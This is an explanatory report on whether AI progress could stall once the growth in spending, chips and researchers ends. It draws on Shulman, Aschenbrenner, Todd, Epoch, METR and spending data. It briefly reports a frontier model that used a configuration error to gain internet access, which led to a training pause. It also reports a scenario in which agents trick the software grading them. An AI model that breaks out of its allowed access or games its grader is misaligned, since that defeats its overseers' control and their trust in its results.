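# How AI progress could stall after very large investments fail to produce general capability

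## The argument that AI progress could stall

AI progress would stall if the rate at which the best AI systems improve fell to a small fraction of its earlier level and stayed there, without anyone choosing to slow it. One argument for expecting a stall is that AI got this far through a rate of investment that cannot last. Over the past fifteen years or so, companies have moved money, chips and scientists into AI much faster than the world economy produces more of them. If they run out of resources to move before AI systems can do most intellectual work, or at least a large part of the research that improves AI, further progress will have to wait for ordinary economic growth.

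Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this outcome on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2023, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, but did not think it was the likely one. He and two later writers concluded from the same facts about money, chips and scientists that very capable AI could well come soon.

### What goes into AI progress

A modern AI system such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it by repeatedly feeding it data, checking its outputs and adjusting the numbers to improve those outputs. Training takes a great deal of compute (computing power), and by 2020 researchers had found that performance rises fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites estimates in *Situational Awareness*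 (2024) that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier.

The inputs to progress are money, compute, researchers and data. Spending is the simplest to increase, because a developer can buy more chips. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, improves as chip makers design faster chips and adapt them to AI work. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, and researchers measure it by how much less compute is needed to get the same result. If a new method gets last year's test score with a third of the compute, software has improved threefold. Software progress comes from researchers, who need compute for their experiments.

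Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from software. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 in a year and software improves by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.5 × 3 = 10.5, or about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Over two such years, it grows by a factor of about 110.

Published estimates are close to that example. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd estimates that training compute grows by a factor of a little over 4 each year. He attributes a factor of 2.5 to spending, 1.3 to faster chips and 1.3 to chips better suited to AI. The table compares his figures with Shulman's and Aschenbrenner's, with their doubling times and orders of magnitude converted to yearly multiples.

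| Growth per year | Shulman, to Patel (2023) | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Todd, 80,000 Hours (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4 | no separate figure | 2.5 |
| Price-performance | 1.4 | no separate figure | 1.7 |
| Training compute | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Software progress | more than 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | more than 11 | 10 | 12 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three authors rely heavily on one research group, Epoch AI, for their rates. In Todd's figures, spending accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth in training compute (on a logarithmic scale), and it is the factor with the most obvious limit.

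The factors are also less independent than multiplying them implies. Shulman warned Patel against attributing measured software gains to ingenuity alone. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and some methods only help in large training runs. If he is right, slower growth in compute would also slow software progress.

### Shulman's scenario

Patel asked whether AI would substantially help with AI research before developers ran out of money and chips. GPT-4 cost perhaps $50 million to $100 million to train. Increasing that cost by four orders of magnitude would bring a single run close to a trillion dollars.

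Shulman asked whether the results of each training run would justify paying for the next. He had no doubt that someone would pay for a $1 billion run. A $100 billion run also seemed feasible to him, because it amounted to several years of the big technology companies' existing research budgets, and because chip factories could switch more of their production to AI chips. In 2021 Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, accounted for less than a tenth of the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, and most of that business was not AI.

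A trillion-dollar training run needs new chip factories, which take years to build, and nobody will pay to rush them unless AI is already earning enormous sums. Shulman thought AI might earn that much. A system near human ability could do perhaps $10 million worth of skilled work a year on a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars, and at that return buyers could afford ten times the price to get factories built sooner.

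If AI has not become that good, progress stalls. In this scenario, developers reach the $100 billion run, but software progress falters over the next few years and general capability still does not arrive. Physicists and people from other parts of computer science had been moving into AI and speeding it up, but as AI's share of all researchers grows, fewer remain to move. Inputs then grow only with what Shulman called "the slow grind" of economic and population growth. Patel put this at 2% a year, a rate at which a budget takes 35 years to double. This scenario involves no crash, war or ban. Developers keep trying, but their resources barely grow each year.

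Shulman told Patel that the inputs to the scale-up "probably would" be enough for AI to start accelerating its own development. For that reason, he placed much of his probability of advanced AI in roughly the decade after 2023.

### The premises

Written out as an argument, the scenario needs five premises:

1. Recent AI progress came from fast growth in the inputs.
2. That growth is largely a one-time reallocation, so it must end.
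3. The compute that developers have bought by then does not reach general capability.
4. Software progress does not close the gap, because the supply of recruits runs out.
5. AI systems do not take over the research in time.

If all five hold, progress slows to roughly the pace of the wider economy.

General capability here means an AI system's ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do, including AI research, with no more supervision than a skilled employee needs. Most writers call something like this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions vary.

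The amount of an input used for AI can grow because the total supply grows or because AI takes a larger share of it. Growth in AI's share is a one-time reallocation from other uses. The share can rise very fast while it is small, but it cannot pass 100%, and once it stops rising, the amount used for AI can grow only as fast as the total. A $100 billion training run is 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy. If spending on the largest run kept multiplying by 2.5 every year from there, it would exceed the world's entire output in under eight years.

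By October 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that AI was using around half of TSMC's most advanced chip production capacity, most of which had until recently gone to mobile phones. One more doubling would use up the rest, and after that the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Todd worries more about factories and the machines inside them than about money, since he thinks AI could soon earn enough to pay for trillion-dollar investments. Premise 2 holds whether money or factory capacity runs out first, but the date the growth ends depends on which does.

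Some of the gain in price-performance is also one-time. Aschenbrenner points out in *Situational Awareness* that AI hardware improved faster than chips usually do because designers specialised it, moving from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers. Designers can't shorten the numbers many more times.

Nobody knows how much effective compute general capability takes, so premise 3 is a guess, and the amount needed could be within reach of the scale-up or far beyond it. More compute also might not help if developers have nothing good to train on. In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw a real chance of a stall for this reason, because one leading model had trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while a public collection of web pages held about 30 trillion with duplicates removed. That worry has since weakened, because developers now have models attempt problems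 with checkable answers and train on the attempts that succeed. 80,000 Hours judges that this largely solves the data shortage, though it works best for mathematics and programming. Todd still sees the strongest case for disappointing progress in work whose quality is slow or hard to check.

Premise 4 holds only if each discovery is harder than the last, so that steady progress takes an ever larger workforce, and the workforce also stops growing. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Not all of them do research, but the world does not have enough physicists and programmers for many more tenfold increases across the industry.

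### Why AI need not be fully capable to prevent a stall

AI systems could replace the human recruits lost under premise 4. If they can do enough of the research, software progress continues, even if they remain very bad at running a business or diagnosing a patient. Premise 5 therefore concerns the research-automation threshold, which is lower than general capability. It is the level at which AI systems add about as much to AI research as the human researchers do.

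Shulman gave Patel rough figures for how AI could speed up its own development. A tool that makes researchers 0.1% more productive makes almost no difference. When AI raises their productivity by 50% to 100%, a lab gets the results it would have had with up to twice as many people. In his illustration, software progress might then double effective compute every four months instead of every eight. The resulting better systems then raise productivity by more, perhaps 200%.

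Such systems could have glaring weaknesses, but they are cheap enough that a lab could run thousands of them in place of one worker and take a majority vote among their answers. It could also have them write far more practice problems for training than anyone would pay people to write. An AI that matched people in every respect would be far past the threshold. Shulman estimated that if the world's yearly output of advanced chips ran such software, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

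He thinks extra labour could outrun the growing difficulty of research, based on the history of computer hardware. While computing per dollar improved about a million times, the research effort needed to keep it improving rose only 18 times. With human researchers, meeting that increase means hiring more people. If the computers themselves could do the researchers' work, a million times more computing would supply far more than the extra effort needed. This evidence is about chips, though, and the trade-off may be less favourable for AI software.

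Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, also argues that AI needs to automate only AI research, not the whole economy. A researcher at a leading lab reads papers, thinks of experiments, writes the code for them and interprets the results, all on a computer, so robotics and laboratory work can lag without delaying that automation. But he has in mind systems that do the researcher's entire job, whereas Shulman's argument requires less.

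The lower bar may not be much lower. Patel objected that the slowest part of an organisation sets the pace of the whole, so AI that does everything except the work of the few best researchers might speed up progress very little. Shulman granted that there was "a lot of truth" in this. The more a lab's progress depends on its hardest tasks, the later automation helps, and in the extreme case AI needs something like general capability before it helps much. Premise 5 would then be hardly any stronger than premise 3, and the argument for a stall would be much more convincing.

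In an example from 80,000 Hours, coding takes half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so the engineer gets through about 1.8 times as much work. Todd offers this as a reason for doubt because the gain is far short of tenfold. Yet an 80% gain is within the range that Shulman thought sufficient, even though half the job is no faster. Still, an engineer who works 80% faster does not necessarily produce 80% more AI progress, since experiments need chips and somebody has to choose which ones to run.

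### Aschenbrenner's and Todd's versions

Aschenbrenner restated the argument in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series, whose title ends "It's this decade or bust". He had once been sceptical of forecasts that singled out the present decade, because they seemed to flatter the people living in it. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty was over how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI requires, rather than how many years. Improvements in chips had historically delivered at most 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, but he expected more than ten in the 2020s. That would give the 2020s a much better chance than later decades of reaching the amount AGI requires.

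Afterwards he expected "a long, slow slog". Clusters of chips costing $100 billion to $1 trillion would be about the most that companies, or even countries, could afford, and budgets would then grow only with the economy, at 2% a year. Specialising hardware would bring no further gains. Most of the talented scientists and engineers would already be working on AI. He was least sure about algorithms, where he predicted slower improvement but no hard limit. This is where premise 4 is most open to challenge.

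Todd argues in an article for 80,000 Hours that, for progress to continue, AI revenue has to grow fast enough to pay for each new round of training, and AI has to start contributing to research before the supply of human researchers runs out. He expects it to be clear between 2028 and 2032 whether both will happen.

Both writers used premises 1 and 2 to argue that AGI may come early, but someone who expects a stall can fully accept that part of the argument. If inputs are growing fast and that growth has to end soon, a breakthrough is most likely in the next few years, and progress will be slow afterwards if none has come. So evidence that the scale-up is running into limits does not by itself favour either outcome. The outcome depends on how far AI has got when the limits take effect, and whether it can do research by then.

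Todd also allows for a middle course between the two. Very roughly, he gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to progress that starts to slow around 2029 but still produces transformative AI before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades in which the world looks fairly normal. In the middle course, the inputs run short, but AI is already so close to automating research that it reaches that point despite slower growth. A lasting stall therefore requires both that the scale-up end and that AI still be far from automating research when it does.

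## What counts as a stall

Commentators have used "stall" for a disappointing model, a bad month for technology shares and a test on which scores stopped rising. The stall in Shulman's scenario is narrower and has to meet conditions on rate, duration and cause. Each condition needs a rough threshold before anyone can check whether AI has stalled.

### Rate, duration and cause

In this report, a stall means that progress falls to a quarter of its current rate, so that four years bring what one year brought before. The exact fraction is a judgement, and a fifth or a third would work nearly as well, but a half would be too mild. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one number, has risen 90% faster since April 2024. Halving the current rate would therefore return progress to roughly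 its pace in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and hardly anyone thought AI was stalling.

A year is too short a period for judging a stall, but two years allows for a lull like the one that followed GPT-4's release. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for a record length of time. It came out in March 2023, and progress sped up 13 months later. Anyone who declared a stall in early 2024 because nothing had clearly beaten GPT-4 would have done so just before that speed-up.

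The condition about cause excludes stalls that result from decisions to slow AI down, but not those that are side effects of other decisions. A stall still counts if it happens because investors stop funding a lab they expect to lose money on, or because planning rules happen to keep data centres off the electricity grid. A stall caused by a treaty capping the size of training runs would not count, however long the treaty held. The difference matters because people who chose to slow AI can change their minds, and progress may then resume within weeks, but a change of mind doesn't help if the money, chips or ideas have run out.

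### How scenario studies draw the line

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four trajectories: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence rules none of them out.

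In Progress Stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The stall could happen because larger models or more training in reasoning stop producing gains, or because developers can't get more compute and data. It could also result from a sharp drop in investment, public caution, or policy that holds AI back deliberately or by accident. Progress Stalls compares this trajectory to that of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

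In the Progress Slows scenario, AI progress is more like antibiotic discovery after the 1960s, when researchers had used up the easy finds. Larger models still perform better, but by less than developers hoped, and investors become less willing to pay for the next round. By 2030, AI systems can do well-specified tasks that take a person hours or days, but people still set the tasks and review important decisions.

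Hobbs and colleagues quantify these trajectories using the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They start from a horizon of 137 minutes for software tasks at a 50% success rate, doubling every seven months. Under Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stays at about four hours. Under Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and the horizon reaches about two days by mid-2030.

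If the Progress Slows scenario continued past 2030, it would turn into a stall. Each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before, so the first takes 7 months and the seventh takes 7 × 1.3⁶ ≈ 34 months, nearly five times as long. The first six add up to about 89 months. The rate would drop below a quarter of its starting value after about seven and a half years, around 2033, without a sudden break for observers to notice.

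Progress Stalls requires a sharper slowdown than Shulman's scenario, with almost no further improvement, but it allows for more causes, including deliberate policy. The main argument given against it is that some new algorithms are likely to appear by 2030, and that even disappointing returns from scaling would bring some improvement. This is a good argument against a complete plateau, but a much weaker one against a fall in progress to a fifth or a tenth of its earlier rate.

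The paper's figures were also out of date almost immediately. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. That is three times the level at which the horizon was supposed to stop rising.

In Slow Burn, one of five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), progress slows after 2028. Compute is short, current model designs reach their limits, and good data is lacking for many specialised jobs. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and speeds up AI research without fully automating it, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work. Slow Burn has the lowest capability score on a five-point scale, but even that score represents systems "substantially more capable than those available today". The scenario gives no rate of progress after 2028, so it could describe either a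 stall or a slowdown.

The Government Office for Science scores capability and adoption separately. Its Slow Burn scenario scores 1 on both. Another scenario, Open Frontier, also scores 1 on capability but 3 on adoption, because businesses turn to cheap models that anyone can download. AI use could therefore spread quickly during a stall, and slow uptake by businesses is not evidence that the models have stopped improving.

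Share prices are an equally poor guide to whether progress has stalled, because competition can sharply lower a company's valuation whether or not the technology is advancing. Both scenarios include a market correction in 2028, and in Open Frontier it begins when customers leave the leading developers for cheaper rivals.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote a scenario in which the duration of the plateau is decisive. In Plateau, from CFG's *The future of AI*, developers run out of high-quality data. AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for users, learn to trick the software that grades them. Businesses adopt AI slowly, funding dries up, and progress has flattened by late 2026. A fictional leading company then stakes everything on one training run with five times the compute of any earlier public model.

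CFG gives the story two endings. In one, the run yields only modest gains and AI shares plunge, though tens of millions of people keep using the tools they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival matches it within four months. The endings share a history up to the start of 2027, so an observer at that point could not have known whether progress had stalled or only slowed temporarily.

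The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, also puts a plateau at the low end of its range. This is probably not an independent judgement, because the OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes that paper as a contribution to the report.

### The two main yardsticks

Once models score near the maximum on a test, researchers call it saturated, and flat scores on it are no evidence of a stall. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a high-school mathematics competition, so its successors could gain at most 0.4 percentage points there, however much better they were.

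Epoch's index avoids this by using the results of many models on many tests to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. As old tests saturate, harder ones measure progress on the same scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, trained to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

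Individual scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch's 90% interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about six months of progress. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether ten points near 170 represent the same gain in ability as ten points near 130, so "a quarter of the earlier rate" is less exact than it looks. The index also measures only the abilities its tests cover. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported, based on a new test built around a complex board game, that AI struggles to learn from experience. The index could keep rising for years even if that weakness persisted.

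METR's time horizon has more natural units. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, and is always much shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 217 minutes and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, so a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean that people can leave the model to do a job of that length unsupervised.

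After an expansion in January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks that it expected to take a person eight hours or more. Once a model succeeds at most of those, METR has little data left for estimating the model's time horizon. The best models had reached 12 hours by February, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Until METR adds longer tasks, the time horizon is nearly useless for detecting a stall, because a flat line could mean either that models had stopped improving or that the suite lacked tasks hard enough to show further improvement.

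### The "wall" of 2025

In 2025 many people speculated publicly that AI had hit a wall. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model, but people involved in developing it suggested that the extra size had improved it less than earlier increases had improved previous models. Users who compared answers on the website LMArena did not prefer it to an updated version of the older GPT-4o, though OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its output. GPT-5, released that August, did not impress them either.

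Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons to distrust those votes. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on the mathematics competition where GPT-4o had scored 42%, and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, up from GPT-4o's 2. People who never ask a chatbot for advanced mathematics or complex code would not have noticed these gains, and many disliked GPT-5's more reserved tone. GPT-5 also may not have been a much larger model. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used, and it charged the same for GPT-5's output as for GPT-4o's. If OpenAI did not scale the model up, GPT-5's reception is not evidence about the effects of scaling.

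The worry had some basis, because GPT-4.5 was an attempt at greater size and the gains from size alone looked weaker. But by then developers were getting large gains from reasoning training. Even if the best models had advanced at only 6 points a year, the rate Epoch measured without reasoning training, that would have been about 40% of the actual pace, a marked slowdown but not a stall. The best systems in fact kept improving as fast as before. The best score rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, and METR's 50% horizon more than tripled in about six months.

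### The training pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed on 1 October after tightening its security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, about 3% of a year, according to the headline of The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

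That same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It still completed training runs between July and October for three new models that it has not released, according to METR findings reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

These pauses don't meet the definition because they were too short and had the wrong cause. A longer one would be harder to classify. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading labs to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If the labs slowed down for two years and investors lost interest in the meantime, the index would flatten, and outsiders could not tell how much of the flattening was voluntary until the labs tried to speed up again.

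### A test for a stall

A workable test for a stall is whether the best score on Epoch's index grows at less than a quarter of its 2024–2026 rate for two years, with no pause in force at the leading developers. That rate was 14 to 16 points a year, so a quarter of it is 3.5 to 4 points. Starting from 167 in September 2026, a stall would leave the best score below about 175 in September 2028, while the recent trend would take it to 195–199. That gap is several times the uncertainty in any one score. Nothing published by early November 2026 points to a slowdown of this size.

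The test is slow, since companies would have spent two more years' budgets before it produced a result. It would also miss anything the labs keep private. METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data, which included results for unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimated that growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

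That estimate is fragile. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), but all of these figures are above 1.

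The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI developing its own successors), adds that, judging by the released models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. This gap between public and internal models could also make progress seem to stall if labs stopped releasing their best work. It could hide a real stall too, because a lab with several finished models in reserve could keep releasing improvements for months after its research had stalled.

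Even if every model were public, the test could miss a stall in some kinds of work. Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to benchmark and to train on, so the index could keep rising while AI got no better at the hard-to-check work Todd worries about.

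## How long spending can keep multiplying

The best public record of AI spending is the capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which own a large part of the world's AI data centres. In 2025 the four spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other lasting assets. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more. Premise 2 implies that growth like this has to end, but whether it ends in 2027 or in the 2030s matters a great deal.

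The autumn earnings reports hardly changed the total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' latest guidance for 2026 to $720–740 billion, including about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google and $135–145 billion from Meta. Microsoft cut its plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of that spending has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's share, for example, was outside its cloud division.

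For 2027, Amazon has promised only to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars, which would be growth of about 37%. Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre owners will spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), but even that would be growth of only about 59%.

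Newer spenders could make up the difference. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to increase its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Adding SpaceX's figures to Fitzgerald's trillion raises the growth rate from 37% to 56%.

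The companies are also running out of their own cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Until then they could raise AI spending by using cash they would otherwise have saved or paid to shareholders. They could redirect that cash only once, and little of it is left, so further growth has to come from higher profits or outside investors. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

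### Where 77% a year leads

The table extends the 2026 growth rate to 2030 and compares the result with the current size of the US economy (roughly $32 trillion a year) and the world economy (roughly $120 trillion).

| Year | Capital spending at 77% growth | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% | 1% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% | 2% |
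| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 13% | 3% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 22% | 6% |

If both economies grow by 5% a year, including inflation, the 2030 shares fall to about 18% and 5%. All private investment in the United States, from houses to oil wells, is somewhat less than a fifth of GDP, so four companies would be spending about as much as the entire American private sector invests. This is technically possible because they also build in other countries, but people almost everywhere would have to build much less of everything else.

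Even if the 77% growth rate is a fluke of 2026, slower growth would only delay the limit by a few years. At 40% a year, spending would pass $2.8 trillion in 2030 and reach $7 trillion around 2033.

### The price of one training system

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, did the same kind of arithmetic for a single training system in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). His costs include the chips, networking, buildings and cooling. The largest systems in 2024 had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $45,000 each, or $4–5 billion in total. His example for 2026 is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips. These come in racks of 72 that cost about $4 million each, so the system costs $22–28 billion.

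The cost therefore grows about 5.5-fold in two years, or 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the 2028 figure "borderline plausible". He thought the 2030 system probably could not be built unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Nesov's step for 2026 has roughly come true. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Nesov had in mind the Abilene site, whose developer aimed for 1,200 megawatts in 2026, so the largest working site was about four-fifths of that size. The 2028 step looks easier now than when he wrote. SpaceX's $278 billion for 2027 is meant for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, and about half of that would pay for a $140 billion system, though the company may not spend it all or may divide it among several systems.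 The 2030 step, at $770 billion, would still cost more than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend in 2026.

Commenters on Nesov's post argued that Nvidia would have to accept a lower profit margin if customers stopped raising their budgets, and that the resulting price cuts could make data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov accepted about 60% as the most that anyone could save. That would reduce the price of the 2030 system from $770 billion to about $310 billion, but at his rate of growth it would return to $770 billion in little more than a year. Google already gets part of this saving by designing its own chips.

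Nesov's training systems also grow faster than the companies' total spending. The cost of one system would rise from about 3% of the four companies' capital spending in 2026 to about 11% in 2030. Developers can sustain this for a while through another one-time reallocation, moving compute within their labs from other uses to training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that labs could keep multiplying training compute by five each year for another year or two this way, even if their total compute grew more slowly.

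### Construction times

Bigger projects take longer, however much money is available. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at each level of spending.

| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
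| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | New equipment in an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the lead time for building. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times as much money at once. They prefer to increase it in steps, perhaps tenfold, and to see what each step earns before they pay for the next. Longer lead times slow spending because they delay the evidence about returns, and therefore the decision to continue. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch's estimate is about 2035.

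Events in the following year went against the part of this argument about investors. The four big companies raised their 2026 spending plans from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion in July, long before most of the new data centres could have earned anything. They and their shareholders were betting on a trend. Physical delays, such as Microsoft's late deliveries, have so far taken $5 billion off a total of more than $700 billion. Construction can also be faster than the usual one to two years. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI itself allows that each tenfold increase might add only four months. Its forecast of a slowdown may still prove right at the next increase in scale, when companies will have to wait for chip factories.

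### Power, memory and chip factories

A single site with a million chips needs more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch assumed two to three years for AI, since developers can pay more and can reopen closed plants. Some developers also buy their own generators. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed in September to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not confirm it.

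These methods work for a few sites at a time. Spending of $7 trillion in 2030 would be ten times the 2026 level, so developers would have to add about ten times as much electricity supply that year as in 2026, unless equipment needs far less power per dollar by then.

AI chips also need a kind of fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They can make more by switching factory lines from ordinary memory for phones and computers, but once they have switched most of those lines, they have to build new factories. While they build, buyers with bigger budgets bid up the price. Spending can then keep growing for a year or two while the compute it buys grows much less, so a rising capital budget is not proof that the inputs to AI are still growing as fast.

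Processor factories have the longest lead times. In 2025 one of Nesov's commenters estimated that AI accounted for 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production, and in October 2026 80,000 Hours estimated that it accounted for half. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but if they are roughly comparable, most of the easy growth has already happened.

The same commenter split the growth of the largest training systems into better chips (1.35 times a year), more AI chips made (1.65) and a larger share of them in one system (1.5). Together these give about 3.3 times a year, close to the 3.55 that Nesov calculated from spending. Chip production and that share both have to grow more slowly eventually. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a limit around 2028. A factory takes four to five years to build, so companies would have to start about now on one meant to supply chips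 in 2030. They would be building for a market ten times as large, before anyone knows whether it will exist.

### What a trillion dollars a year has to earn

Investors will keep funding data centres only if AI earns enough to repay them. Suppose that companies spend $1 trillion in one year and divide it as Google did in the third quarter of 2026, with 65% for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centres. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres 7 to 40 years, for which 20 is a reasonable middle figure. Suppose also that investors want a return of 10% a year and that the companies repay them in equal yearly instalments, as on a mortgage.

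The servers then cost about $149 billion a year and the data centres $41 billion, or $190 billion together. AI companies also have to pay for staff, electricity and marketing, so only part of AI revenue can go towards this. If half of it can, the trillion dollars requires $380 billion of AI revenue every year for six years. One leading lab's actual share is close to half. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 ($8.95 billion of $16.3 billion), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), though that spending includes electricity and the cloud companies' profits.

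Companies that spend a trillion dollars every year soon have to recover the cost of several years' purchases at once. After six years, they need about $2.3 trillion a year in AI revenue. If spending instead grows 77% a year, it totals $15.4 trillion from 2026 to 2030, and AI would have to bring in nearly $6 trillion in 2031.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made a rougher calculation of this kind in 2024. He doubled Nvidia's yearly chip sales to cover the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. By this calculation, AI needed to earn $600 billion, far more than it was earning. The same rule requires two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on data centres, so the $725 billion planned for 2026 requires about $1.45 trillion over time. The rule is lenient because it leaves out any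 return for investors. Cahn expected investors who built too much to lose money and start-ups to benefit from cheap compute.

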